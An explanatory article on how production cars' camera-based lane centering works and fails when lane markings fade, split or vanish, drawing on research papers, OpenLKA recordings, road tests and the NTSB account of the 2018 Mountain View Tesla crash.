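# Missing lane markings and rare combinations of conditions in autonomous driving

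## How does a car use a camera to stay in its lane?

Lane centering is a driver assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it near the middle of its lane. In production cars it relies mainly on a camera behind the windscreen and software that finds the painted lines in the camera's images. Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) that cars stay within about 0.2 m of the lane centre on flat, nearly straight roads with clear lines. The function can fail where the paint has worn away, where snow or glare hides it, or where the road has no lines. Failures often require several ordinary conditions at once, such as a faded line on pale concrete at dusk. No manufacturer can list or test every such combination. Engineers call a situation an edge case if it is missing or under-represented in the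 data and requirements behind a system, which may therefore handle it badly.

### Who watches the road

Several functions with similar names help a driver stay in lane. Lane departure warning alerts the driver as the car approaches a line but does not steer. Lane keeping assist (LKA) steers the car back when it drifts toward a line. According to *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, LKA does nothing while the car is within a dead band around mid-lane, whereas lane centering steers all the time. Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues use "LKA" for systems that centre the car continuously. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a supervising driver.

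The standards body SAE International sorts these functions into levels from 0 to 5. The main distinction in its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), is whether the person in the driver's seat is driving.

| Function | SAE level | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning, lane keeping assist | 0 (warnings and momentary help) | The driver |
| Lane centering alone | 1 | The driver |
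| Lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead | 2 | The driver |
| Automated driving that may ask the driver to take over | 3 | The system, until it makes that request |
| Automated driving that never requires a takeover | 4 (limited conditions), 5 (all conditions) | The system |

SAE International and NHTSA classify LKA differently. SAE's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes LKA from driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment, while NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* gives it as an example of Level 1. Under either classification, the driver has to watch the road. The same is true of hands-free systems such as Ford's BlueCruise. J.D. Power's *Lane Departure vs. Lane Keeping vs. Lane Centering Tech* explains that BlueCruise remains at Level 2 because the driver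 must pay attention and be ready to take full control. Under the SAE standard, a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver. According to NHTSA, no Level 3, 4 or 5 technology is on sale to American consumers, so in any car they can buy, the driver is the backup when the camera misses a lane line.

Each function also has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. For camera-based lane functions, the ODD includes visible lane paint. *Projecting Lane Lines from Proxy High-Definition Maps for Automated Vehicle Perception* (Carow, Kadav and colleagues, 2023) describes this ODD as limited to roads with uncovered lane lines, and estimates that about 70% of US roads are in snowy regions.

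### Finding the lines in the image

*Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (Abramov, Bayer and colleagues, 2017) describes a production camera from the supplier Continental. The camera sits above the rear-view mirror, has a 53-degree field of view and produces images of 1176 by 640 pixels. Its software finds the lane up to 90 m ahead when light and weather are good and the markings are clear.

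Few pixels cover that distance. If such a camera sits 1.3 m above a flat road, a point 10 m ahead appears roughly 150 pixel rows below the horizon, a point at 50 m about 30 rows below, and a point at 90 m only 17. A 10 cm wide stripe of paint spans about twelve pixels at 10 m and little more than one at 90 m. A higher-resolution camera would increase all of these numbers by the same factor.

Early software found lane markings using rules that engineers wrote by hand. Huang, Moore and colleagues, in *Finding Multiple Lanes in Urban Road Networks with Vision and Lidar*, built two such detectors for a driverless car that competed in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest. One slid a filter along each row of the image to find bright bands as wide as a painted line should appear in that row, using a narrower filter for rows nearer the horizon. It then joined the strongest responses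 into smooth curves. The other looked for pairs of roughly parallel edges with a brighter strip between them. Such rules also respond to things that resemble paint. Abramov and colleagues mention that street writing, kerbs and the shadows of guardrails can cause false detections if the software ignores the real width of a marking.

Huang and colleagues argued that lane markings will "continue to be maintained indefinitely" because they matter so much to public safety, and that designers of self-driving cars can therefore assume markings will be common.

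Neural networks have since replaced most of the hand-written rules. They learn from images in which people or mapping software have marked the lines. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo et al., 2024) divides these networks into two families. Segmentation networks label the parts of the image that belong to a line and sort them into separate lines, before or after the labelling. Detection networks start from many candidate lines, then score each one and adjust its shape in a single step. Both must output each line as a curve or an ordered set of points, because the planning software cannot compute a lane centre from unsorted pixels.

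Most datasets used to train lane-detection networks mark the complete line, even where a vehicle or bad weather hides part of it. A network trained on them learns to infer the hidden parts from the surroundings. This helps when a lorry blocks the camera's view, but it also means that a line in the network's output doesn't prove that there is paint on the road.

### Detection confidence

The detector gives each line a detection confidence, an estimate of how likely the line is to be real. The software typically discards lines that score below a threshold. The method of Abramov and colleagues also weights points by confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that doubtful points affect the fitted curve less.

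Systems rate lane detection on different scales. Wang and colleagues read a "lane detection level" from the internal data network of production cars. A level of 0 means no line, 1 a clear line, 2 a blurred line and 3 a clear line of a special type, such as dashed or yellow, so a higher number does not mean a better detection. The researchers also used the percentage score from openpilot, a driver assistance system from comma.ai, and treated 90% or more as normal, 80 to 90% as ambiguous and anything lower as a problem.

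In the networks that *GFSR* (2026) examines, the score for each detected line indicates whether the line exists, but it does not correlate strongly with how accurately the network has drawn the line's shape. A filter that uses only this score can keep a high-scoring but misplaced line and discard a more accurate one that scored lower.

### From the image to the road

Parallel lines converge in a photograph, so the software has to convert image positions into positions on the road. The usual method, inverse perspective mapping, treats the road as a flat plane. A point that appears v pixel rows below the horizon then lies at a distance

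d = f·h / v

where h is the height of the camera and f its focal length in pixels (about 1,180 for the Continental camera). The formula is accurate close to the car and fragile far away. An error of one row shifts a point at 10 m by about 7 cm and a point at 90 m by more than 5 m. If the nose of the car dips by a tenth of a degree, the whole image moves by about two rows. Hills and rough surfaces break the flat-road assumption as well, and He and colleagues note that the projected lane can then be wrong even when the detector has found the lines correctly. Some newer networks avoid this step and predict the lines in three dimensions directly.

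The next step is to describe the lane with a few numbers. The usual model is

y(x) = y₀ + ψx + ½κx²

and its symbols have the following meanings, with left as positive throughout:

- x is the distance ahead of the car, in metres.
- y(x) is the sideways position of the lane centre at that distance, measured from the line on which the car is pointing.
- y₀ is the sideways offset, the value of y at the car itself. Its size is the car's lateral deviation.
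- ψ (psi) is the heading angle between the direction of the car and the direction of the lane, in radians.
- κ (kappa) is the curvature, one divided by the radius of the bend.

Abramov and colleagues add an x³ term for curvature that changes along the road, since highway engineers design bends to tighten gradually. *K-SMPC* (2023) points out that the offset and heading terms depend on how the car moves, while curvature depends only on the road. When both lane lines are visible, the simplest way to find the centre is to fit a curve to each line and average the coefficients, as *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes for a small model car.

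Lane estimates from single images jitter because dashes come and go and a shadow may hide a line for a few frames. Most systems therefore smooth the lane over time, often with a Kalman filter. The filter shifts the previous lane estimate according to the car's measured speed and rate of turn to predict where the lane should now be. It then blends this prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. This makes the steering steadier but adds some delay when the road changes. The filter can also carry an old lane forward for a while after the lines have gone, but errors build up during that time, as the next section explains.

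Even with smoothing, the lane estimate gets less accurate with distance. Abramov and colleagues compared their estimated lane with an accurate map over 24 km of motorway driving. The typical error was 0.10 m at the car, 0.28 m at 60 m ahead and 0.64 m at 120 m. Their test car had a second, sharper camera and also tracked the vehicles ahead, so a system with only the production camera would probably be less accurate at long range.

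### From the lane to the steering wheel

The control software then chooses a path, which Becker and colleagues call the reference trajectory. This is usually the lane centre, though some systems keep closer to the inside line on a bend, as many human drivers do. The software compares the car's position and heading with this path, calculates the correction, and sends it to the power steering, typically as a torque.

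Take a car that is 0.4 m to the right of the lane centre on a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 m. The lane centre is to the car's left, so y₀ = 0.4. The driver has nudged the car slightly toward the centre, and its nose points 0.01 radians (about half a degree) to the left of the lane's direction. Seen from the car, the lane therefore points slightly to the right, and ψ = −0.01. The curvature is κ = 1/500 = 0.002 per metre. At 30 m ahead the lane centre lies at

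y(30) = 0.4 − 0.01 × 30 + ½ × 0.002 × 30² = 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.0 m

to the left. One simple steering rule is to follow the circular arc that starts in the car's present direction and passes through that point. For small angles the arc has a curvature of 2y/x², here 2 × 1.0/900 = 0.0022 per metre, or a radius of 450 m. The car must turn a little more tightly than the road, because it has to follow the bend and also make up its offset. A fraction of a second later the software repeats the calculation with a new image, and as the car nears the centre the arc relaxes toward the 500 m of the bend.

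The bend contributed 0.9 m to that result, more than twice the initial offset. At 30 m and beyond, much of the steering depends on the curvature estimate, which comes from the distant part of the image, where a painted line is only a few pixels wide.

### Why a car can still run wide

A car may not follow its lane even when it has estimated the lane correctly. Designers cap the steering torque so that the driver can always overpower the system. Becker and colleagues give the example of a cap of 3 newton-metres in either direction, and note that it may limit which bends lane centering can operate on. Designers also limit how quickly the steering can act. In openpilot, according to comma.ai's *Safety*, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways, so that the driver has time to react to a wrong command.

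Wang and colleagues calculate how these caps limit a car on a bend. On a road without banking, a car at speed v on a bend of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. They assume the steering torque is proportional to this acceleration, so doubling the speed on the same bend requires four times the torque. If a car's torque cap allows 2.5 m/s², the tightest bend it can follow has a radius of 250 m at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and 360 m at 30 m/s. The 500 m bend in the example needs only 1.25 m/s² at 90 km/h, which is well within that cap.

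The more suddenly a bend begins, the faster the steering torque has to build up. At constant speed, the required rate is proportional to v³ times the change in curvature per metre of road, so at twice the speed the torque must build up eight times as fast. Wang and colleagues recorded a Hyundai Ioniq 5 entering a sharp left-hand bend and ending up 1.2 m to the right of the lane centre, which they cautiously attribute to a cap on torque or steering rate. A car 1.9 m wide has only 0.8 m to spare on each side when centred in a 3.5 m lane.

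### Systems that skip the lines

In the modular design described so far, one part finds the lines, another estimates the lane and another steers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) stresses that this lets engineers test, debug and replace each part separately. An end-to-end network is trained as a whole to produce a path or a steering command, and it need not find the lane lines first. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that "end-to-end" once meant a direct step from camera to steering, whereas many current systems keep some internal structure and train all of it toward the final driving behaviour. Openpilot already uses this approach on the road, and *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) explains that its steering model learns from recordings of human driving without hand-written behaviours. In the recent version that *Lao Siji* (2026) builds on,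 an image encoder with about 353 million parameters feeds a much smaller network that outputs the planned path. Such a network can in principle use kerbs, verges and other traffic as well as paint, and a later section looks at how well that works without lines. The caps on steering still apply. *Limitations*, a page of openpilot's documentation, lists sharp curves among the situations the system may not handle, because its steering torque is limited by design.

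## What happens inside the system when the lane lines disappear?

When a lane line disappears from the camera's image, the software can keep projecting the previous lane ahead for a while, estimate the lane from the one remaining line, or hand the steering back to the driver. It can also follow some other line by mistake, which is usually the most dangerous outcome because the car keeps steering as if nothing had happened.

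### How a line is lost

A detector finds paint by its contrast with the road. Suppose that on dark, dry asphalt the camera records the paint at a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road at 60. The difference is 140, and the edges of the stripe are obvious. (These values are only illustrative.)

Many minor roads have no lane lines, and most lines stop at junctions. The strongest edges in the image are then those of a kerb, a verge or a surface repair. A network that has learned to fill in hidden lines may still output a line where none was painted.

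Traffic and snowploughs wear lane paint away in patches. Close to the car, each remaining patch of paint covers many pixels, and the detector can join the patches up. Far ahead, each pixel averages paint and bare road, so with half the paint gone, the difference in brightness between line and road falls from 140 to about 70. The detector therefore tends to lose the distant part of the line first, and the curvature estimate depends on that part. *OpenLKA* (2025), a collection of recordings from production cars, includes one in which the car detected neither of the worn edge lines and strayed 0.8 m from the lane centre.

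Snow hides the lane lines and adds other edges where tyres have cleared tracks. A film of water acts partly as a mirror, reflecting the sky by day and sending the headlight beam forward, away from the camera, at night. In one heavy-rain recording in *OpenLKA*, lane detection became very weak and the car moved more than 1 m to the right. Spray from other vehicles can also block the view, as can a lorry, whose lower edge, like a lane line, is long, straight and roughly parallel to the lane.

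Even intact paint can be hard to detect if the road is nearly as bright. If the paint records at 200 and pale concrete at 170, the difference is only 30, no more than a stain or a joint might produce. If half of the paint had also worn off, the difference would be 15. Wang and colleagues show a detector failing because of low contrast on a white line over white pavement.

Stray light from glare in the lens brightens the whole image, and when the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the difference in pixel value between paint and pavement shrinks. Direct sun, or its reflection off the road, can also push both to the maximum value of 255. The difference is then zero, so no later processing can recover the line.

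### Carrying the old lane forward

Software regularly has to bridge short gaps in lane markings. A dashed line on an American motorway typically has 9 m of bare road between 3 m dashes, and a car at 30 m/s crosses each gap in 0.3 seconds. During the gap, the Kalman filter has no new detection to correct its predictions. It can still update the offset and heading from the car's own motion, but not the curvature of the road ahead, so it either keeps the last curvature value or changes it according to its model.

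The cost of a wrong curvature is easy to work out. In a 3.6 m lane, a car 1.9 m wide has 0.85 m on each side when centred. If the held curvature is wrong by Δκ (delta kappa) and the car follows it exactly, the sideways error after x metres is

e = ½ · Δκ · x²

A car that keeps going straight as the road enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, a gentle curve by motorway standards, has a curvature error of 0.001 per metre. It drifts only 4 cm over a 9 m gap, which is harmless, but uses up the full 0.85 m after about 41 m, or 1.4 seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

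| Curvature error (per metre) | Radius of the bend, if the car holds a straight lane | Distance until the car touches the line | Time at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 4,000 m | 82 m | 2.7 s |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 m | 58 m | 1.9 s |
| 0.001 | 1,000 m | 41 m | 1.4 s |
| 0.002 | 500 m | 29 m | 1.0 s |

Because the error grows with the square of the distance, a car that touches the line after 41 m is 3.4 m off course after 82 m, almost a full lane over. Slowing down does not change these distances, but it gives the system more time to respond. At 15 m/s, the car takes 2.7 seconds to travel 41 m. If the car also has a heading error of 0.01 radians toward the same side, it reaches the line sooner, after 32 m, or 1.1 seconds at 30 m/s.

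When the lane lines disappear, the system can rely on the last lane it detected for a few tenths of a second on almost any road, but for several seconds only if the road keeps the same curvature.

### Building a lane from one line

Often only one of the two lines disappears. The software can then place the lane centre half a lane width from the remaining line. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018), an older research system, derives the lane in each image from a pair of lines, or from one line and the previous lane width, or else reports no measurement. When it has only one line, its Kalman filter leaves the stored width unchanged so that an assumed width isn't treated as a new measurement. Where markings stay faded for a long time, or at an intersection, the system can enter a "disabled" state and output no lane. Wang and colleagues observed that some production cars have a related fallback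 and can plan a correct path from only the line detected with higher confidence.

Estimating the lane centre from one visible line and an assumed width fails when the lane changes width. The error in the centre is half the error in the width, so if a 3.6 m lane narrows to 3.0 m at roadworks, a car that still assumes 3.6 m will sit 0.3 m off centre, which is tolerable. An exit is worse, because the one visible line may be the one that leads toward the ramp, and a car that keeps a fixed distance from it will follow it.

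### Handing the steering back

A system that has lost the lane can stop steering and leave the driver to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a car's steering function switched off without any warning 2.4 seconds before impact. The car had left a motorway for a curved ramp at 111 km/h, on a clear evening with poor light. The driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before impact, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. The paper does not establish whether the camera had lost the lane lines, but the crash shows how little time a driver can have to react when the steering stops in a bend.

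Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate input. They report an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In that average time, a car with the curvature error of 0.001 travels 82 m and ends up 3.3 m off course.

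Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a study of Level 3 driving, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.30 seconds.

Liang and colleagues calculate a shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers across four vehicle manufacturers. Even after 1.14 seconds, the car in the example is 0.59 m off centre and moving toward the line at about 1 m/s. To stop the drift in the remaining 0.26 m, the driver has to add roughly 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration to the 0.9 m/s² that the bend already requires. An alert driver could do that by steering firmly and immediately.

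Most of this research concerns Level 3. The evidence that drivers using lane centering react faster is not encouraging, even though they are supposed to be watching the road already. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, none of the 32 drivers stayed in the lane when a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to get their hands back to the wheel. Li and colleagues put the minimum time for taking over the steering at 1.87 seconds. That figure is rough, since it adds a time from tests with obstacles to one from tests on bends, but their drivers were experienced and knew what was coming, so other drivers may need longer.

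Some researchers use a looser limit, since a car can cross a line without crashing. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, and treats the car as a single point. By that measure, the car in the example has to move 1.8 m, half the lane width. This takes 2.0 seconds, which is still less than the 2.72-second average.

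### Following the wrong line

Many things in a road scene look like lane lines. *Vision-Based Robust Lane Detection and Tracking under Different Challenging Environmental Conditions* (2022) lists guardrails, the edges of vehicles and cracks, tunnel walls, painted arrows and the windscreen wiper. Old markings at roadworks and the sealed joints between strips of pavement can also look like lane lines. Wang and colleagues found that when a lane line is missing, some production cars detect the wrong line and stray far from the lane centre.

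Whether such a mistake reaches the steering depends largely on how certain the detector is. A Kalman filter combines its prediction with the new detection as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance that the filter assigns to the detection. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 0.2 m, so P = 0.04, and a pavement seam puts the detected lane centre 1 m too far left. If the detector gives the seam a low score and the filter therefore uses a typical error of 1 m for the detection, K is about 0.04 and the estimate moves 4 cm. If the score is high and the filter uses 0.1 m, K is 0.8 and the estimate moves 80 cm in one step.

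Engineers can block such jumps by rejecting any detection that lies too far from the prediction. The 2022 method similarly looks for each line only near its previous position. Its developers measured how far the lines moved in the image over more than 300 frames and found an average of less than 6% of the image width. The narrower search helps with faded and dashed lines and excludes a guardrail several metres away.

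Checking for jumps in a line's position between images does not help much where the line splits. At the start of an exit, the correct line and the wrong line coincide, then separate slowly. If they diverge by 1.6 degrees, a car that follows the wrong one at 30 m/s moves sideways at about 0.8 m/s. At 20 images per second, that is about 4 cm per image, too little to look like a jump. The car reaches the edge of its lane in about one second, and detection confidence stays high throughout.

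Losing the lane is safer when the software recognises the loss, because it can then warn the driver, slow the car or stop steering, which gives the driver something to react to. A confident wrong detection triggers none of these responses. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases in which the car misreads the road and keeps driving without issuing a takeover request. The driver then has to notice the problem from the car's movement alone. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of the lane more often.

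There is some evidence of silent failures on real roads. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. They compared the lane status on the dashboard with the detection confidence of a separate camera running openpilot. In half of the episodes in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard showed the lane as detected throughout.

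When the two disagreed in this way and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied by more than 50 cm within three seconds in 46% of cases, against 6% when openpilot's confidence was not low. The difference is probably somewhat overstated, because openpilot also supplied the position readings, which get noisier when its confidence is low. The recordings also come from a collection of difficult drives, and a low score from openpilot doesn't prove that the car's own camera had lost the line.

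### The Mountain View crash

The best-documented case of a car steering out of its lane at a split is a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. The car ran a version of Tesla's Autopilot that Tesla was already replacing. The main account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents.

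A 38-year-old engineer was driving a Tesla Model X to work, south on US Highway 101. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was controlling his speed and steering. He was in the second lane from the left. The lane to his left was about to split off as an exit, where one solid white line divided into two. The gore area between the two lines was a paved triangle not meant for traffic. It was 192 m long and widened to 5.3 m, so the lines spread apart at an average angle of 1.6 degrees. A concrete barrier stood at the far end, behind a crash attenuator, a cushion designed to crumple.

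The gore's right-hand line was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane. This line had worn and faded over the first half of the gore, while the left-hand line was more visible. There were no markings inside the triangle.

The car's data log gives the sequence.

| Time before impact | Distance to the attenuator | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 s | 286 m | 106 km/h | Autopilot is following a car about 25 m ahead |
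| 5.9 s | 171 m | 103 km/h | Autopilot turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left; it detects no force from the driver's hands |
| 3.9 s | 114 m | 100 km/h | The Tesla is roughly centred between the two lines of the gore; the car ahead is no longer in its path, and it starts to accelerate toward its set speed of 121 km/h |
| 1.9 s | 58 m | 105 km/h | The Tesla is still accelerating |
| 0 s | 0 m | 114 km/h (71 mph) | The Tesla hits the attenuator |

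The turn to the left was mild, with a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 m/s², as in an ordinary motorway bend. A cap on steering torque like the one described in the previous section would therefore not have prevented it. Autopilot gave no alert as the car entered the gore. The collision warning and automatic braking did not respond either, because Tesla had designed them to detect other vehicles, not crash attenuators.

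The driver neither braked nor steered, although he had 5.9 seconds from the start of the turn, more than twice the average takeover time. The NTSB found that on two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, Autopilot had also steered left at what appeared to be the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the car within two seconds. On 19 March he messaged a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again.

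On the day of the crash, a game was the frontmost app on his phone, and the phone's data traffic was consistent with online play. In the 19 minutes before the crash, Autopilot twice showed a visual alert because it detected no hands on the wheel, and once it added a sound. It gave no such alert in the final six seconds. At that speed, behind another car on a divided highway, the software allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before its first alert.

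The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot turned left. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane lines, or had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The car's final position, centred between the gore's two lines, is consistent with the software having mistaken them for the edges of a lane. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that an investigator told the board that video which might have settled the question was lost when the crash wrecked the car's computer.

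The sun's role is also uncertain. It was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's line of sight and 26.5 degrees above the horizon. When investigators drove past at the same time of day, they saw only minor glare and could see the lines, but the glare may have affected the camera differently. They also could not tell whether the driver was holding his phone.

According to the agency's finding of probable cause, Autopilot steered the car into the gore area because of system limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The agency named the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. Another car had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it.

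Human drivers also had trouble at this spot, where vehicles had struck the attenuator at least five times in the three years before the crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reported in *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) that lane markings and road seams at splits seemed to confuse a Tesla Model S during test drives elsewhere. IIHS engineers had seen similar trouble with Level 2 systems from other companies.

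In July 2023, Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak testified about how Autopilot steers, in a lawsuit the driver's family had brought against the company. The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024) published parts of his testimony. "As long as there are painted lane lines, the system will follow them," he said. He added that the system did not use maps to check whether a road was suitable. This rule works only if the camera finds the lines of the car's own lane, but the two lines of a gore area are also painted.

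According to Tesla data that the family's lawyers discussed in court, the car had swerved near this place eleven times in the months before the crash. It corrected itself seven times, and the driver had to step in four times. These different outcomes for the same car at about the same place suggest that the result depended on details that varied from one drive to the next.

Nine days before the crash, Tesla had released software that was better at recognizing poor and faded markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to this car, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. In June 2018 it released another version, which alerts drivers much sooner that their hands are off the wheel if the software detects an unusual lane line, or if it finds no valid line and no car ahead to follow. That version also added a warning and hard braking for certain unknown objects in the car's path.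 The Washington Post notes that the updates did not make Autopilot switch itself off where lines fade. The NTSB could not say whether the updates would have prevented the crash.

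## Which roads and weather make production cars lose their lane?

In recordings of production cars that strayed or stopped steering, the most common conditions are faded lines, lines barely brighter than the pavement, and sharp bends. In road tests, cars also had these problems at ramps and turn bays, where a line stops or splits. In tests in low sun, rain and snow, cars lost lines that they might find easily on a clear, dry day.

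### The OpenLKA recordings

Much of the evidence from public roads comes from *OpenLKA*, which contains 389 hours of driving in 62 car models. Three professional drivers recorded 323 of those hours, starting in May 2024, in 19 models that they rented at Tampa airport in Florida. They used lane centering whenever feasible. Members of the comma.ai community supplied the other 66 hours, much of it manual driving, from more than 80 cities worldwide. In the rented cars, a device on the windscreen filmed the road and recorded messages from the car's internal network. It also ran openpilot's vision model, which analysed the images but did not steer.

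Wang and colleagues searched these recordings for failures. They classed a lateral deviation of more than 0.25 m as significant, and a deviation of more than 0.65 m, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. At a deviation of 0.65 m, a car 1.9 m wide in a 3.6 m lane is only 20 cm from the line.

Every recording with a significant deviation or a disengagement went into a failure set, which Yang and colleagues put at 4,947 one-minute clips, or about 82 hours. For comparison, Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of normal driving of roughly the same size. A disengagement counts as a failure even if the system loses the lines, warns the driver and stops steering, which may be the safest response.

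Wang and colleagues divide the failures into errors of perception, planning and control. In a perception error, the camera software misses a line or puts it in the wrong place. In one recording, a car on a white road with white lines strayed 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, almost to the edge of its lane, while a large lorry was passing on that side. The driver took over, which Wang and colleagues believe prevented a serious accident.

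A planning error happens when the software finds the lane lines but chooses a poor path from them. At a merge where the lines were clear, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 m to the left as the right side of its lane changed, and its lane centering later disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the middle of its lane where the road divided. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line continues unchanged. But the two cars were on different stretches of road, so the recordings cannot show that the Ford would have handled the Hyundai's merge better.

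In a control error, the software has a good path but the car cannot follow it, as with the Ioniq 5 that ended up 1.2 m off centre on a sharp bend. Outsiders cannot inspect the manufacturers' software, so all three categories are inferences from the signals on the car's network.

### Conditions that recur in the failures

Faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp bends were the main single factors in the failure set. *OpenLKA* attributes more than 60% of recorded disengagements to some form of poor visibility. Faded lines were often combined with poor light, a complicated road layout or bad weather. Where several strong factors occurred together, cars often strayed by more than 0.8 m and the driver had to take over at once.

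Wang and colleagues also trained two standard machine-learning models to predict whether a car would stay centred, stray by at least 0.25 m or disengage. Road curvature and the state of the lines affected the predictions most, followed by weather and lighting. The risk of straying rose significantly on bends with a curvature above 0.006 per metre (a radius under 167 m). Reliability typically fell at speeds above 98 km/h.

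An analysis of the same failure set by Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same pattern. Openpilot's detection confidence was low in 8% of seconds on clear lines, 13% on faded lines, 18% on low-contrast lines and 24% where something covered the lines. After the researchers adjusted for speed, bends, traffic and other differences, the remaining gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

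Reports of lost lanes varied considerably by make of car. Hyundai dashboards reported a lost lane in about 23% of seconds on faded lines and 14% on clear lines. Toyota dashboards showed the opposite pattern, with 21% on faded lines and 31% on clear ones. A statistical model that used only which car was driving predicted these reports almost as well as one that also used the road and the weather. However, the makes drove different routes, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

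These findings don't give a failure rate per kilometre. According to an earlier paper on *OpenLKA*, the Tampa team deliberately chose demanding roads. Wang and colleagues then picked out the failures. If faded lines appear in a third of the failures but also on a third of the roads, they may add no risk. The sample of normal driving helps with this, but it comes from the same unusual mix of roads.

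The road and weather labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, assigned them from the video. Its overall accuracy was above 94% on 2,000 images that people had also labelled, although it tended to rate conditions as worse than people did.

The position measurements are a greater weakness because they come from openpilot's vision model. *OpenLKA* calls them "not perfectly exact" and reports two checks on them. Openpilot's distances to the left and right lines add up to a nearly constant lane width, and changes in the estimated position match the car's measured sideways speed.

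A wrong position could pass both checks. If openpilot consistently placed both lines 20 cm too far to the left, the measured lane width and sideways speed would still be correct. Openpilot's measurements are also probably least accurate on faded lines, where many of the failures occur.

### How far do cars run wide on bends?

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the relationship between curvature and lateral deviation:

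deviation = −8.327κ + 0.214

The deviation is in metres, and κ is the curvature. The minus sign means that cars drift toward the outside of the bend. Human drivers in the collection tended to steer slightly toward the inside instead. The equation accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the data (R² = 0.673).

The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size does not match the examples in the same paper. If κ is measured in 1/m, a curvature of 0.006 adds only 5 cm to the deviation, less than a quarter of the constant 0.214 m that applies even on a straight road. Curvature alone would explain the Ioniq 5's 1.2 m deviation only if the bend had a radius of about 7 m, close to the tightest turn a car can make.

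One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues plotted curvature in a different unit. Another is how they fitted the line, using only data from around the sharpest part of each bend, whereas the Ioniq 5 fell behind while the curvature was still increasing.

A linear equation may also be a poor fit. A car with capped steering torque should follow gentle bends well but drift outward quickly once it reaches the cap. With a cap equivalent to 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car can follow a bend of 167 m radius at up to 73 km/h. An average over many cars and speeds would hide that threshold. The equation is therefore better evidence that cars drift outward than of how far they drift.

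### Ramps, turn bays and lines for other traffic

Lines in good condition can also mislead a car. Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues at Texas A&M studied this problem for Minnesota's transport department in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness* (2024). They drove four 2022 models through 37 sites around Minneapolis, by day and at night, and let the cars steer as much as possible. The Ford Explorer, Tesla Model Y and Toyota RAV4 had lane centering, while the Toyota 4Runner had only lane departure warnings. They did not drive every car at every site.

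The Tesla drove normally at every motorway site chosen to compare line width, pattern or contrast. Most problems occurred at ramps and at turn bays, the short lanes that open beside the main lane for turning traffic. The edge line stops or bends away there, and cars drifted toward the opening or drove into it.

| Place | Ford Explorer | Tesla Model Y | Toyota RAV4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 35W, day and night | Normal | Normal | Had trouble finding the lines throughout; the driver had to steer |
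| Ramp on Interstate 494, night | Pulled into the gore area, then disengaged | Normal | Pulled onto the ramp |
| Turn bays on Highway 55, day | Pulled left and disengaged | Pulled somewhat into the bays | Pulled left at one bay and disengaged at others |
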